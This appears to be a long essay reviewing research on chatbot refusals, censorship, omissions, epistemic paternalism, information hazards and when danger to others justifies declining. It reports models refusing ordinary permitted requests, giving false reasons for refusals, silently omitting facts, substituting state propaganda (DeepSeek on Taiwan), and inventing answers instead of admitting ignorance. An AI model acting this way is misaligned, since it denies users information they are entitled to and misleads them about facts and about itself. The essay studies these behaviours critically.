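The Chinese model Wenxiaoyan seldom declined to describe Chinese figures, but it often left out facts about them that most other models mentioned. Refusal rates alone would miss these omissions. The evidence is thin, because Noels and colleagues counted a crime as omitted only when at least 80% of the models mentioned it, and in English only nine of the 57 figures born in China met that standard. The models with the most omissions also tended to write shorter answers, so some facts may be missing only because the answers were brief.

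### Refusing a subject or refusing a side

A model might refuse a political request because of its subject or because something in the request is harmful. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* tries to separate these causes by asking models about the same subjects in two ways. The first uses 3,600 provocative prompts, half based on tweets that the platform had removed or withheld and half on prompts considered sensitive in China, adapted to other countries. The second reduces each prompt to its topics and asks, in effect, "Can you answer questions about this?"

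If a model still refused, the researchers classed the refusal as political censorship, on the grounds that the neutral question contained nothing harmful. They measured how far refusals fell as

S = 1 − R_c / R_r,

where R_r is the refusal rate for the provocative prompts and R_c the rate for the neutral ones. GPT-4o refused 37.4% of the provocative prompts and 7% of the neutral ones, so

S = 1 − 7 / 37.4 ≈ 0.81,

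which means that about four-fifths of its refusals disappeared. For a version of DeepSeek R1, refusals fell from 25.8% to 11.8%, giving S ≈ 0.54. Llama 3.3 70B went from 32.5% to under 1%. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate on the neutral prompts, at 26.7%, but this figure is unreliable. About 87% of its responses were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the calculation left them out.

The results show that models seldom treat a whole political subject as off limits. They are weaker evidence about censorship, because a model that agrees to answer questions about a subject may still decline the question that follows, and because some of the provocative prompts were not harmful. One was about how to undermine the "One China" principle in international forums, to strengthen Taiwan's claim to sovereignty. Qwen 2.5 refused to explain this, although it is ordinary diplomacy, but did explain how France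 might challenge the authority of the European Union.

A model that will discuss Taiwan's status in general but won't help anyone argue for independence scores low for censorship on this measure. Mill would have considered this serious censorship, because he wanted people to hear an opinion from someone making the best case for it. Comparing a model's responses to requests for opposite sides, as Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt did with their posts about sport, is a better test of whether it favours an opinion.

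### Refusals change without notice

Most of these studies tested models once, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports repeated tests of OpenAI and DeepSeek models between July and September 2025. About every two weeks, the researchers asked the models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, while DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. On subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31%, GPT-4.1 refused 4.9%, and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

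Some refusal rates changed suddenly. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. That same week, Texas legislators passed a bill allowing people to sue distributors of abortion medication. The researchers say the two could be connected, but they had no direct evidence of this, and OpenAI announced no change.

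The increase in the abortion figure came from only two pages, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. A model can also respond differently to the same request, so the researchers sent GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and "Skilled worker" zero times. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests. A single test can therefore miss a refusal that most users would get.

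Asking a model to repeat an article is also an unusual request. GPT-5 declined to repeat a page about the Weinstein effect, the wave of sexual misconduct allegations that followed those against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, but offered an overview. A user who wanted to learn about the subject would have lost little. These tests are better for detecting changes in a model's behaviour than for estimating how often ordinary users go without an answer.

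A model's refusal rate can fall while its behavior gets worse. In February 2025 DeepSeek refused to repeat text about Taiwan in English, Chinese, Spanish and French, but repeated it in Russian. By April it was replacing the text with a statement that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". The researchers left such replacements out of their refusal rates, so DeepSeek would have improved by that measure.

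### Help with breaking unjust rules

Some moral questions come up when a user wants help. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) examined requests for help getting around rules that don't deserve obedience. They had an AI model write 1,290 requests and filtered out any where a reasonable person might defend the rule. Some rules came from an authority with no right to make them, some were unfair in themselves or unfairly applied, and others were sound but the user had a good reason to break them. The rule-makers ranged from national governments to landlords and churches. The researchers also included requests to evade fair rules, for comparison.

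Eighteen versions of models from seven families gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of those about fair ones. Their responses therefore depended partly on whether the rule was fair, but they still refused about three-quarters of the requests the researchers thought deserved help. Many requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. When the researchers excluded those, the models still refused 59.6% of the rest.

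The researchers call this "blind refusal", because they think models decline to help break a rule regardless of whether anyone should obey it. The evidence does not fully support that name. They counted a response as a refusal if it offered sympathy, alternatives or legal routes but did not help the user break the rule. By this standard, a chatbot that told a tenant how to challenge a discriminatory housing policy would have refused, though many tenants would find that advice more useful than a way of hiding a child from the landlord. Another AI model, used as a judge, classified about 70% of the unhelpful responses as mentioning some harm separate from the rule. The researchers think that figure is too high, but some of the refusals evidently had grounds other than the rule.

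In 57.5% of the cases about bad rules, the judge found that the model had considered whether the rule deserved obedience. Human reviewers found this less often than the judge did, so the true figure is probably lower. In many cases, the model considered whether the rule was unjust but still withheld practical help.

A model that explains why a housing rule is unjust but won't say how to get around it has not suppressed an opinion. For Mill, whether it should help would depend on the likely harm and benefit. This reasoning is harder to apply to the scenario in which a journalist is trying to evade an authoritarian government's censorship. Refusing the journalist helps suppress opinion, because other people may never read the reporting.

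Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with only 8% to 11% of the requests about bad rules, while Grok 4 helped with 58%. But Grok 4 also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules, so it was more permissive without being much better at distinguishing bad rules from fair ones. A developer could reduce refusals by copying Grok, but getting a model to help the journalist and not a burglar is much harder. Two of the researchers write in *Blind Refusal*, an article in the newsletter Philosophy of Computing, that Claude and Gemini often considered whether the request was valid and what would happen if they helped.

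### Stated reasons and unintended patterns

A model's explanation of its refusal is weak evidence of the cause. The model writes the explanation as it writes everything else, by producing text that fits the conversation, and doesn't consult a record of why it refused.

The explanations can still be useful, because many of them imply claims researchers can check. In two cases, for example, the stated reason can't be the whole explanation. The models that cited a rule against criticising named leaders still wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III. GPT-4.1 said that an article on the persecution of the Uyghurs was too long to repeat, yet it repeated more than 380 longer articles.

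Showing that a stated reason is false does not reveal the true one. Nobody at the companies wrote the models' explanations, so a false explanation does not mean that a company is hiding a political reason. Gemini 3 Pro's references to Thai law show that it associates criticism of the king with legal danger, but not that Google told it to enforce that law.

Several ordinary processes could make a model's refusals politically uneven without anyone intending it. For example, a model's training text may contain plenty of jokes about American presidents but mention criticism of the Thai king mainly in reports of arrests. Training that rewards caution about danger could then make the model refuse requests about Thailand more often. The Board thinks weak associations like this may explain some of its results, while more consistent refusals probably come from later training.

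Classifiers can have the same effect. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged Wikipedia pages on subjects sensitive in China more often than pages in any other category, and the most common label was violence. Pages about persecution and rebellion often describe violence, so a filter meant to catch gore could block them without any political purpose. The same classifier flagged an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

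Governments can also influence a model without contacting its developer. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes research, published in *Nature*, on models trained on text that governments had influenced. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said that people generally don't consider China one. When they asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to change chatbots' answers.

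Tests of a model's output can show that it is able to answer and that it treats similar requests differently, but not why. Finding the reason requires other evidence, such as a company's training instructions, a government order, or an experiment that changes only one part of the training. The case against Chinese models is stronger than the case against American ones partly because the Chinese government has published its rules and described how it enforces them.

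The Oversight Board published its results in July 2026, so the companies have had the chance to learn that their models protect some rulers more than others. If their later models show the same gap, it will be harder to explain as an accident that nobody had noticed.

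## Does a withheld answer leave people less informed or less happy?

A refusal does the harm Mill feared only if it changes what somebody knows. The popular argument assumes that refusals do this, and that knowing more makes people happier. Researchers have hardly tested refusals directly, so most of the evidence on the first assumption comes from related subjects, such as China's internet and the use of chatbots in elections.

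### Free access to a blocked internet

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment that separates having access to information from using it. From 2015 to 2017, they gave randomly selected university students in Beijing free use of a tool that bypasses the Great Firewall, while a control group stayed behind it. For the first four months, they also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, first with newsletters and then with quizzes that offered small prizes.

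Access alone had very little effect, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Nearly half the students never used the tool, and fewer than 5% of those without encouragement used it to read foreign news. The encouraged students went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. About 23% of them later paid to keep the tool.

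Reading the news made these students 42.4% more likely to know about events such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, and 13.7% more likely to know about foreign protests such as the Arab Spring. They also trusted the Chinese government less, expected slower growth, and were 64% more likely to plan to study abroad, though no more likely to protest. Across all the measures, Chen and Yang estimate that the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, a real but modest change. Only some of that change is clearly a gain in true belief. Learning that a protest took place is such a gain, but lower trust in a government is an attitude that other informed people might dispute.

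The knowledge also spread a little. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. This gives some support to Mill's view that silencing an opinion harms the public as well as the person who would have heard it. But Chen and Yang thought the spread was too weak to inform the student population as a whole.

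Yang told the American Economic Association, "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too." This point supports critics of refusals, because people who type a question into a chatbot already want the information, unlike most of the Beijing students. A refusal therefore affects people who would have read the answer. But the experiment is a poor guide to how much they lose, because the firewall blocks entire news organisations for years, while a refusal usually blocks one answer that other sources may carry.

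Withheld answers may also do slower damage. Chen and Yang concluded that the students had underestimated the value of news they had never seen, and that censorship works partly by keeping demand low. Refusals could also keep demand low by teaching people that a subject is improper. In the study of 480 people who rated chatbot replies, Zheng and colleagues found that the type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's judgments of what the chatbot ought to do, while the user's intention accounted for 0.04%. People who see a chatbot refuse seem to infer that it should. The study did not test whether they then stop asking.

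### What people learn from chatbots

People learn from chatbots, so a refusal can leave them less informed. But they apparently don't learn much more from chatbots than they would from a search engine.

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) estimated that up to 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election. They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the four subjects, and rated the statements again. In the main trial, some used a chatbot and others a search engine. On the subjects they had researched, both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, to about the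 same extent. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users.

The claim that the tools are equal needs some caution, because the data are consistent with a modest advantage for either one. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, but the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13, and the overall effect of researching a subject was only 0.26 on the same scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* also notes that the trials covered one country, one election and short sessions with a few models.

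Other trials point in a similar direction. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water, before and after researching it. Chatbot users and search users did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they listed or how well they reasoned. However, a sample of that size could easily miss a small difference, and the researchers cite a much larger set of studies in which people learned more shallowly from chatbots. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (Macdonald, 2026) describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 young voters with no party affiliation talked to a chatbot about the policies they cared about. They learned a good deal about where the parties stood, but the effects on how they planned to vote were weaker.

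None of these trials included refusals, but if people learn about as much from twenty minutes of searching as from a chatbot, then someone who is refused an answer on an ordinary political subject and searches for it instead may lose only some time and patience. However, the trials asked participants to do the research, while a user at home can drop the question after a refusal.

### What users do after a refusal

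It is hard to observe whether users drop a question after a refusal, because logs show only what happens inside one product. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used such logs to compare users who made similar requests. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse one user's request and answer a nearly identical one from another. Comparing the two users therefore comes close to an experiment. Kireyev applied this method to conversations with 15 models and recorded whether the user sent another message.

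Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them refusals may have kept people talking, which Kireyev attributes to users who tried the same request again.

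A user who leaves may have given up, opened a search engine or gone to a rival, and the logs don't show which, or what the person ended up believing. All the models are now old, and Kireyev counts cases where the model said it was unable to help as refusals.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports on interviews with people who had sought mental health support from chatbots and been refused. Some came to accept the refusal, some stopped using the chatbot, and one switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Switching matters to the argument because a refusal doesn't keep an answer from users who then get it from another chatbot.

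Researchers could easily design an experiment that randomly gives people a full answer, an open refusal, a safe completion or a silent omission, leaves them free to look elsewhere, and tests a week later what they believe and how sure they are. None of the studies described here did this. Until someone does, it is reasonable to infer that refusals leave people less informed if they have nowhere else to look, but that inference is weak for people who can and will use a search engine.

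### False answers and admitted ignorance

The argument so far assumes that the withheld answer would have been true. In early 2026, States United's *AI and Elections* tested how AI products answer voters' questions. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT returned incomplete lists of candidates 88.9% of the time, largely because of Arizona's big and changing field. A voter who took such a list as complete would be worse informed than one whose chatbot declined to answer and named the state election office. Partway through the test, Google's AI began returning links instead of written summaries. A list of good links may well be the better reply to a question that models often get wrong, though States United treats the change as a weakness.

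Even leading models have trouble recognising when to decline. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that common tests may encourage models to guess. In a made-up example, two models both fail to answer the same 100 questions correctly. One answers 60 of them wrongly and the other only five, and each declines the rest. A test that counted only correct answers would score the two models equally, even though the first would give its users 12 times as many false answers.

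Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people true answers, invented answers and, for most participants, refusals that admitted ignorance. People liked the true answers best, but they were more satisfied with the invented answers than with the refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the true ones. Explaining the refusals made them more acceptable only when there were few of them. People also didn't think a system's answers were more accurate because it sometimes declined. A developer that trained its model to please users could therefore end up with one that invents answers instead of admitting ignorance.

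The bluffing matters because people act on it. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI persona invented answers to unanswerable questions about half the time, and people accepted the invented answers in more than half of those cases. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also points to experiments in which the methods that made AI more persuasive made it less accurate.

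Mill's argument can support declining to answer, even though he wanted people to hear false opinions. He valued a false opinion because somebody believed it and would defend it, which forced others to recall why they disagreed. A made-up list of candidates has no such defender. Voters receive it as plain fact, with nothing to argue against, and stop inquiring when they ought to continue. "I don't know" leaves them reason to keep looking and tells them something true about their source, which they need in order to judge its other answers.

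This defence covers only admissions that are honest and accurate about what the model can do. A model that says it has no information about a massacre it has learned not to discuss misleads the user about both the massacre and itself. A model that declines every question makes no false statements about the subject, but its users learn nothing from it. Nahar and colleagues mention a version of Llama 3.1 that had the lowest rate of invented answers in one factual test, counting only the questions it tried to answer, but wrongly declined 57% of the questions that had an answer.

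### Withholding evidence for the user's own good

Some refusals aim to protect users from a wrong conclusion. A developer might stop its chatbot from giving the case against a vaccine, for example, because the developer expects people to overrate the risks. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism. Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* uses the term to mean interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to leave them with better beliefs. Withholding a recipe for nerve gas doesn't qualify, because nobody withholds it to improve the reader's beliefs.

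The standard example is a jury, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed in 1991. Judges keep some relevant evidence from jurors, such as hearsay or a defendant's past crimes, because jurors are likely to give it too much weight. Jurors may reach the truth more often without it. This practice conflicts with an attractive principle Goldman considers, that people who control evidence should hand over everything relevant if they can easily do so.

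Even if withholding evidence works for jurors, it may not work for a chatbot's users, because a trial is an unusual setting. The jury has one question to answer, which everyone knows in advance. Lawyers for both sides know what evidence the jury won't hear and can argue about whether to admit it. Joshi points out in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that jurors can look up whatever they like once the trial ends. When a developer keeps an argument out of its chatbot, the restriction has no end date, and there is usually no opposing side to challenge it.

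Bullock asks the more basic question of why better beliefs are worth imposing on anyone. One answer is that they make people's lives go better. In that case epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and it can justify leaving people with worse beliefs whenever that would be good for them. For instance, American officials have exaggerated the dangers of marijuana and crack cocaine. If the exaggerations had kept people healthy, this answer would give no reason to object to them. The other answer is that true beliefs are valuable in themselves. But then it is hard to see why they would justify interfering with a competent adult. Few people think a doctor should force a diagnosis on a patient who has asked not to hear it, just to give them one more true belief.

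A developer could accept the first answer and admit to being an ordinary paternalist. That position is coherent, but the developer would have to defend the refusal by its effects on the user's life. The developer would also face Mill's general objection to compelling adults for their own good, which applies even when the subject is knowledge.

Joshi sets both issues aside and argues that withholding evidence tends to backfire even when the motive is good. In his example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green and wants Peacock to believe it too. He doesn't tell her that Scarlett, Green's former wife, left the house that evening, because he expects her to make too much of it. Peacock comes to the right conclusion about the murder. But she also knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts, and Wadsworth had been running an insurance fraud. With the missing fact, she would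 have realised that Scarlett was part of the fraud. Joshi calls this loss an epistemic spillover.

Suppose a chatbot leaves out a rare side effect of a vaccine so that users don't overestimate the risk. One user had that symptom after her first dose and assumed it was a cold. The omission may give her an accurate view of the vaccine's overall safety, but it hides a fact she needed before her second dose.

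Joshi argues that withholding evidence will usually leave people worse off, because they read most evidence correctly. Joshi is replying to the objection that spillovers might be good as often as bad, since removing a misleading fact could prevent several errors at once. The reply seems right in general but less convincing for subjects close to the one where the paternalist intervened. Someone who overrates the risks of one vaccine may well overrate the risks of others for the same reason. Joshi accepts that an expert may avoid the problem if they can predict that the effects will stay within their own field, but policy questions seldom stay within one field.

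### Does a developer know enough about the user?

Joshi argues that withholding evidence is justified only if the person withholding it is an expert in the subject and in any neighbouring subject the evidence bears on, and has a good idea of what the other person already knows. A developer can hire experts, but it can't know what a hundred million users already believe, because it writes its rules before they type anything. The model is in a somewhat better position because it has access to the conversation, but a few lines of text would not have revealed the first dose and the supposed cold.

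Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, adds that people's questions change as they learn. He imagines someone in a library who overhears a stranger say she wants to read about the Vietnam War, then hides an unreliable book on it before she reaches the shelf. This may help her, but she might have become interested in some side of the war that the book covers well. The person could have found that out by asking her. A chatbot is well suited to asking, and when it consults users, it helps with their inquiry rather than interfering in it.

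Withholding information is more worrying when a powerful institution does it. Aird (2022) argues in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* that only governments and very large companies can withhold misinformation on a scale that makes a difference, and that these are the institutions people should least trust to do it. Goldman himself warned that paternalism by "the state, or any other powerful organ of society" is a different matter from paternalism by an individual. Aird was writing about social media during the pandemic, but the developer of a widely used chatbot has at least as much control over its chatbot's answers as a social media company has over what appears on its platform.

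A chatbot still doesn't have to mention everything. Joshi distinguishes interference from ordinary summarising, where a speaker leaves out detail to avoid overwhelming the listener. Summarising differs in that it represents the evidence fairly and leaves the rest available. By this test, a chatbot can leave out a weak study to save space, but not to keep the reader from believing it.

It is usually better to mention misleading evidence and explain what is wrong with it than to withhold it. Aird gives the example of a US database of health problems reported after vaccination, which people have cited as proof that COVID-19 vaccines are dangerous. A chatbot can say that the reports exist, that anyone can file one, and that a report does not show the vaccine caused the problem. Joshi recommends this approach, following the philosopher Endre Begby. It protects users about as well as silence would,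 and it lets them answer the claim when they hear it from someone else.

### People who would rather not know

Bullock collects cases in which the second step of the popular argument, from true beliefs to happiness, fails. Some patients do not want to know their diagnosis, and some smokers would rather not see the warnings on the packet. In some settings, patients who know more about their operation suffer more anxiety and pain, and have more complications afterwards. Telling people about a drug's side effects can cause them (the nocebo effect). People with an inflated opinion of themselves may be less prone to depression.

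These findings refute the claim that true beliefs always promote happiness. They are much less damaging to the claim that true beliefs usually do, because people who are wrong about the world tend to make bad choices. The students in Beijing became gloomier about the economy when they read foreign news, and the few who owned Chinese shares were more likely to report having sold some. If their gloom was justified, it was useful to them. Mill also didn't equate happiness with cheerfulness, since he thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

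The fact that some people choose not to know something also does very little to justify refusing to answer people who ask. A patient who asks her doctor not to tell her the diagnosis has decided how much she wants to know, and so has a person who asks a chatbot what a diagnosis means. It would be inconsistent to respect the first choice and override the second, unless there is some reason to think the second person isn't able to choose.

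Choosing not to know also differs from not bothering to find out. Someone who has watched a parent die of a disease and declines a test for it knows very well what she is turning down. At least some of the students' indifference to the free tool came from not knowing what it offered, since many of those who tried foreign news kept reading it.

Chosen ignorance does matter when a chatbot volunteers information. A man who asks how to manage the side effects of chemotherapy has not asked about his chances of survival. The chatbot can answer his question and offer to discuss the outlook if he wants to. That leaves the decision to him, whereas a refusal or an unprompted table of survival rates would make it for him.

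### The bridge and the label

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to step onto a bridge that is known to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill thinks an official, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks other people should warn the man and let him cross, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough.

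Mill applies the same reasoning to poisons. The law may require a label saying that a drug is dangerous, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. It should not require a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would make the drug expensive for people with honest uses for it, and sometimes impossible to get. (He also considers a register of buyers as a precaution against crime, but that concerns harm to other people.)

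Bullock's smokers show that Mill overstated his point about labels, since people evidently can wish not to know that something is bad for them. His rule still makes sense for a product someone is about to swallow. The label takes a second to read and leaves the buyer free to go ahead, and without it a buyer who cares about the danger can't act on that concern.

Mill's view of who should weigh the risk at the bridge also applies to refusals, though the two cases differ. A chatbot that declines to answer doesn't seize anybody, and Mill never says that people must help a stranger across. But when an answer could harm only the person asking, the developer usually knows less than the user about why the user wants it. An answer with a clear warning treats the user as Mill would treat the man at the risky bridge.

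Mill also held that if people may lawfully do something at their own risk, others should be free to advise them about it. He had doubts only about advisers who make a living by promoting something harmful, such as the keepers of gambling houses. A company that sells subscriptions to a chatbot is not in that position merely because the chatbot answers questions about fasting, free climbing or drugs. The company would be closer to that position if the chatbot encouraged a dangerous habit because doing so kept people subscribed.

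Mill did not apply the rule about warning to children, to people who are delirious, or to people "in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting properly. They may go onto the bridge without really choosing the risk, so a warning may not be enough.

### A question about a dangerous dose

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The same words could come from a parent whose toddler has got into the medicine cupboard, a person with toothache who has lost count of the tablets, a nursing student, or someone thinking about suicide.

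A flat refusal serves nearly all of them badly. The parent loses time, and the person with toothache may guess and take two more. The maximum daily dose is printed on the packet, so withholding it protects almost nobody. A good answer gives that maximum and, like Mill's label, includes a warning that taking more can cause serious harm even when the person still feels well. It also tells anyone who may have exceeded the limit to call a poison line or the emergency services at once, without waiting for symptoms, and it can ask whether somebody has already taken too much.

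The parent can know that the child needs help now without knowing what amount is likely to kill, and the person with toothache doesn't need that information either. The only user in the list with a plausible need for it is the nursing student, who has textbooks. For someone in a suicidal crisis, it may be the most harmful thing the chatbot could say. The other users therefore lose very little if the chatbot gives a safe completion that omits the amount and tells them it has done so.

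Mill might have been uneasy even about an answer on overdoses that leaves out only the lethal amount. He opposed cutting the number of beer-houses to reduce drunkenness, because it treated working people like children and inconvenienced everyone because of the few who would drink too much. But he accepted controls on selling poisons as long as they did not materially hinder honest buyers. Leaving out the lethal amount seems to meet that condition if the rest of the answer is complete, but refusing to discuss overdoses at all does not.

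The answer should change if the conversation gives the chatbot reason to think one of Mill's exceptions applies. Many people in acute suicidal distress are plausibly in the state of absorption Mill describes. If a user has said that he wants to die, the chatbot has good reason to withhold anything that would help him do it and to focus on his safety. This isn't censorship on the four-condition test, because the aim is to prevent a concrete harm, not an opinion he might form. The conversation doesn't have to end there, since he may still want to talk about why he feels that way, and Mill's argument for discussion applies to that as much as to politics.

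Age is harder to deal with because developers often don't know how old a user is. Even a user who is clearly a child should get the urgent part of the answer, since a ten-year-old who asks about pills may be at home with a younger brother who has swallowed some.

Current chatbots vary a lot in how they handle a person at risk. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined what happens when a user with suicidal thoughts repeatedly turns down suggestions to seek outside help and later changes the subject. While the user was declining, the chatbots kept urging outside help in 55.5% of their replies on average, with individual chatbots ranging from 2.6% to 99.9%. The persistent chatbots did not all keep checking on the user after the subject changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent, then asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies, while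 GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also persistent, asked in 90.7%.

Both users and clinicians in *Beyond the Single Turn* wanted that kind of continuity. Participants suggested that a chatbot could check in after a refusal instead of ending the exchange, for example by asking whether the person had called anyone and, if not, suggesting they stop and call now. Likewise, the man at Mill's unsafe bridge needs someone to stop him and then stay until he has moved away from the edge.

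## When does danger to other people justify a refusal?

Someone who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous may be risking only their own health, but someone who asks for help making a weapon may be planning to harm others, which Mill's harm principle allows society to prevent. Most answers that could help an attacker also help honest people, and a chatbot can seldom reliably tell the two apart. So a developer has to decide how much danger to others justifies refusing everyone who asks.

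### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the harms knowledge can do, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The popular argument against refusals assumes that true beliefs promote happiness, but a true belief reduces happiness when it helps someone harm others.

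Some of these hazards lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a nuclear weapon. Others lie in a general idea, such as the idea that fission could power a bomb, from which a capable physicist may be able to work out the details alone. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, where pointing out information that is already public increases the risk. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm to find the effective ones, so a list of the best candidates saves a great deal of work.

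A chatbot can withhold data fairly easily by leaving out the sequence and explaining the rest. Ideas are harder to withhold because they may be what the conversation is about. Attention hazards weaken the common defence that repeating a fact anyone can look up is harmless. But they also count against clumsy refusals because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

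Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because information has such large benefits and ignorance has dangers of its own, so his catalogue isn't a case for secrecy. He also warns of a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken fragile habits of seeking and reporting the truth. A developer that weighs each refusal separately could easily miss this risk.

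### The recipe and the argument about it

Blasi's and Macleod's readings of Mill would both allow a chatbot to withhold weapon instructions. The justification would be either that such instructions fall outside thought and discussion, like the words that incite a mob against the corn dealer in Mill's example, or that security outweighs the instructions' value.

Neither reading allows a developer to block debate about weapons. Bostrom recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman thought he had been right to join the atomic bomb project, for fear that Hitler would get a bomb first, but wrong not to reconsider once Germany could be defeated without one. A chatbot can discuss whether Feynman was right, whether Truman should have used the bomb and whether any country should keep such weapons, all without giving design details. It can also discuss whether its developer's rule on weapons is too strict;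 refusing to do so would shield the rule from criticism.

Some debates require technical facts. People who oppose funding for a risky virus experiment have to say roughly what it might produce, and that claim is both a policy opinion and a possible idea hazard. It should usually remain open to discussion, because otherwise only insiders could question the policy, but the argument seldom requires the exact procedure.

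Mill thought governments were more likely to abuse the power to prevent crime than the power to punish it, because there is "hardly any part of the legitimate freedom of action" that could not fairly be described as making some crime easier. For the same reason, a chatbot that refused every request that might help a criminal would have to refuse to help with chemistry homework or look up train timetables.

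Mill thought it would be right to ban poisons if people used them only for murder. But people also want poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and restricting murderers' access restricts everyone else's too. Nearly all dangerous questions to a chatbot are like this, so whether to refuse depends on how many askers are malicious and what the answer would add.

### A threshold for answering

Let B be the benefit of an answer to an honest asker, H the harm the answer adds if the asker is malicious, and p the share of malicious people among those who make the request. If the developer refuses everyone, there is no benefit and no added harm. If it answers everyone, the average result per request is

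(1 − p) × B − p × H.

Answering does more good than harm when this is above zero, which means B > p × (B + H). So a utilitarian developer should answer when

p < B / (B + H).

If B = 1 and H = 10,000, the harm from a malicious asker is 10,000 times the benefit to an honest one. The threshold is then 1 / 10,001, or about 1 in 10,000. If a million people ask and 100 are malicious, the benefits total 999,900 and the harm 1,000,000, so they almost cancel out.

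Now suppose the facts are in any library, so H falls to 100. The threshold rises to 1 in 101, so the developer should answer even if nearly 1% of askers are malicious.

H is the uplift, meaning how much the answer raises an attack's chance of success, multiplied by the damage a successful attack would do. If a successful attack would do 1,000,000 units of damage and the answer raises its chance of success by one percentage point, H is 10,000. If the attacker could have learned almost as much from a book, so that the answer raises the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, H falls to 100.

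This calculation omits that honest askers also lose less from a chatbot's refusal if the facts are in any library, so B should fall as well. If B and H fell by the same proportion, the threshold wouldn't change. The library argument works only if availability reduces H more than B, which happens when attackers are more likely than honest users to look the facts up elsewhere. That is plausible for simple facts, since someone planning a murder will go to the library and someone with a passing question often won't. It is less plausible when the facts are scattered across hundreds of papers and the chatbot assembles them.

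The formula is also easy to abuse. Anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify refusing almost anything, because if H is a billion, one malicious asker in a billion is enough. Some catastrophes really are that bad, so a developer can't ignore large values of H. But the developer needs evidence of the uplift as well as the damage, because an outcome that the answer would not make more likely adds nothing to H. B can also be very large if the honest askers include people working on vaccines.

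The formula is for material that can do harm without persuading anyone, so a developer should not apply it to opinions. A developer who did could count "readers may come to oppose vaccination" as a harm and use the formula to justify suppressing the case against vaccines. Mill thought nobody was entitled to make that kind of judgment for others.

### Who estimates the numbers?

The developer estimates all three quantities, and it has incentives both to overstate and to understate them. A company that fears headlines about a terrorist will overstate H, while one that wants to release a model before its rivals may understate it. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. He also notes that scholars are likely to be biased in favour of their own field, which is a reason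 not to leave the estimates to biologists alone.

The share of malicious askers, p, is probably the hardest to estimate, because developers can't see askers' intentions. OpenAI used a model to sort prompts by intent for its research on safe completions, and Yuan and colleagues report that it leaned towards caution, labelling some arguably legitimate requests malicious. A developer that used such labels without correcting them would overestimate p.

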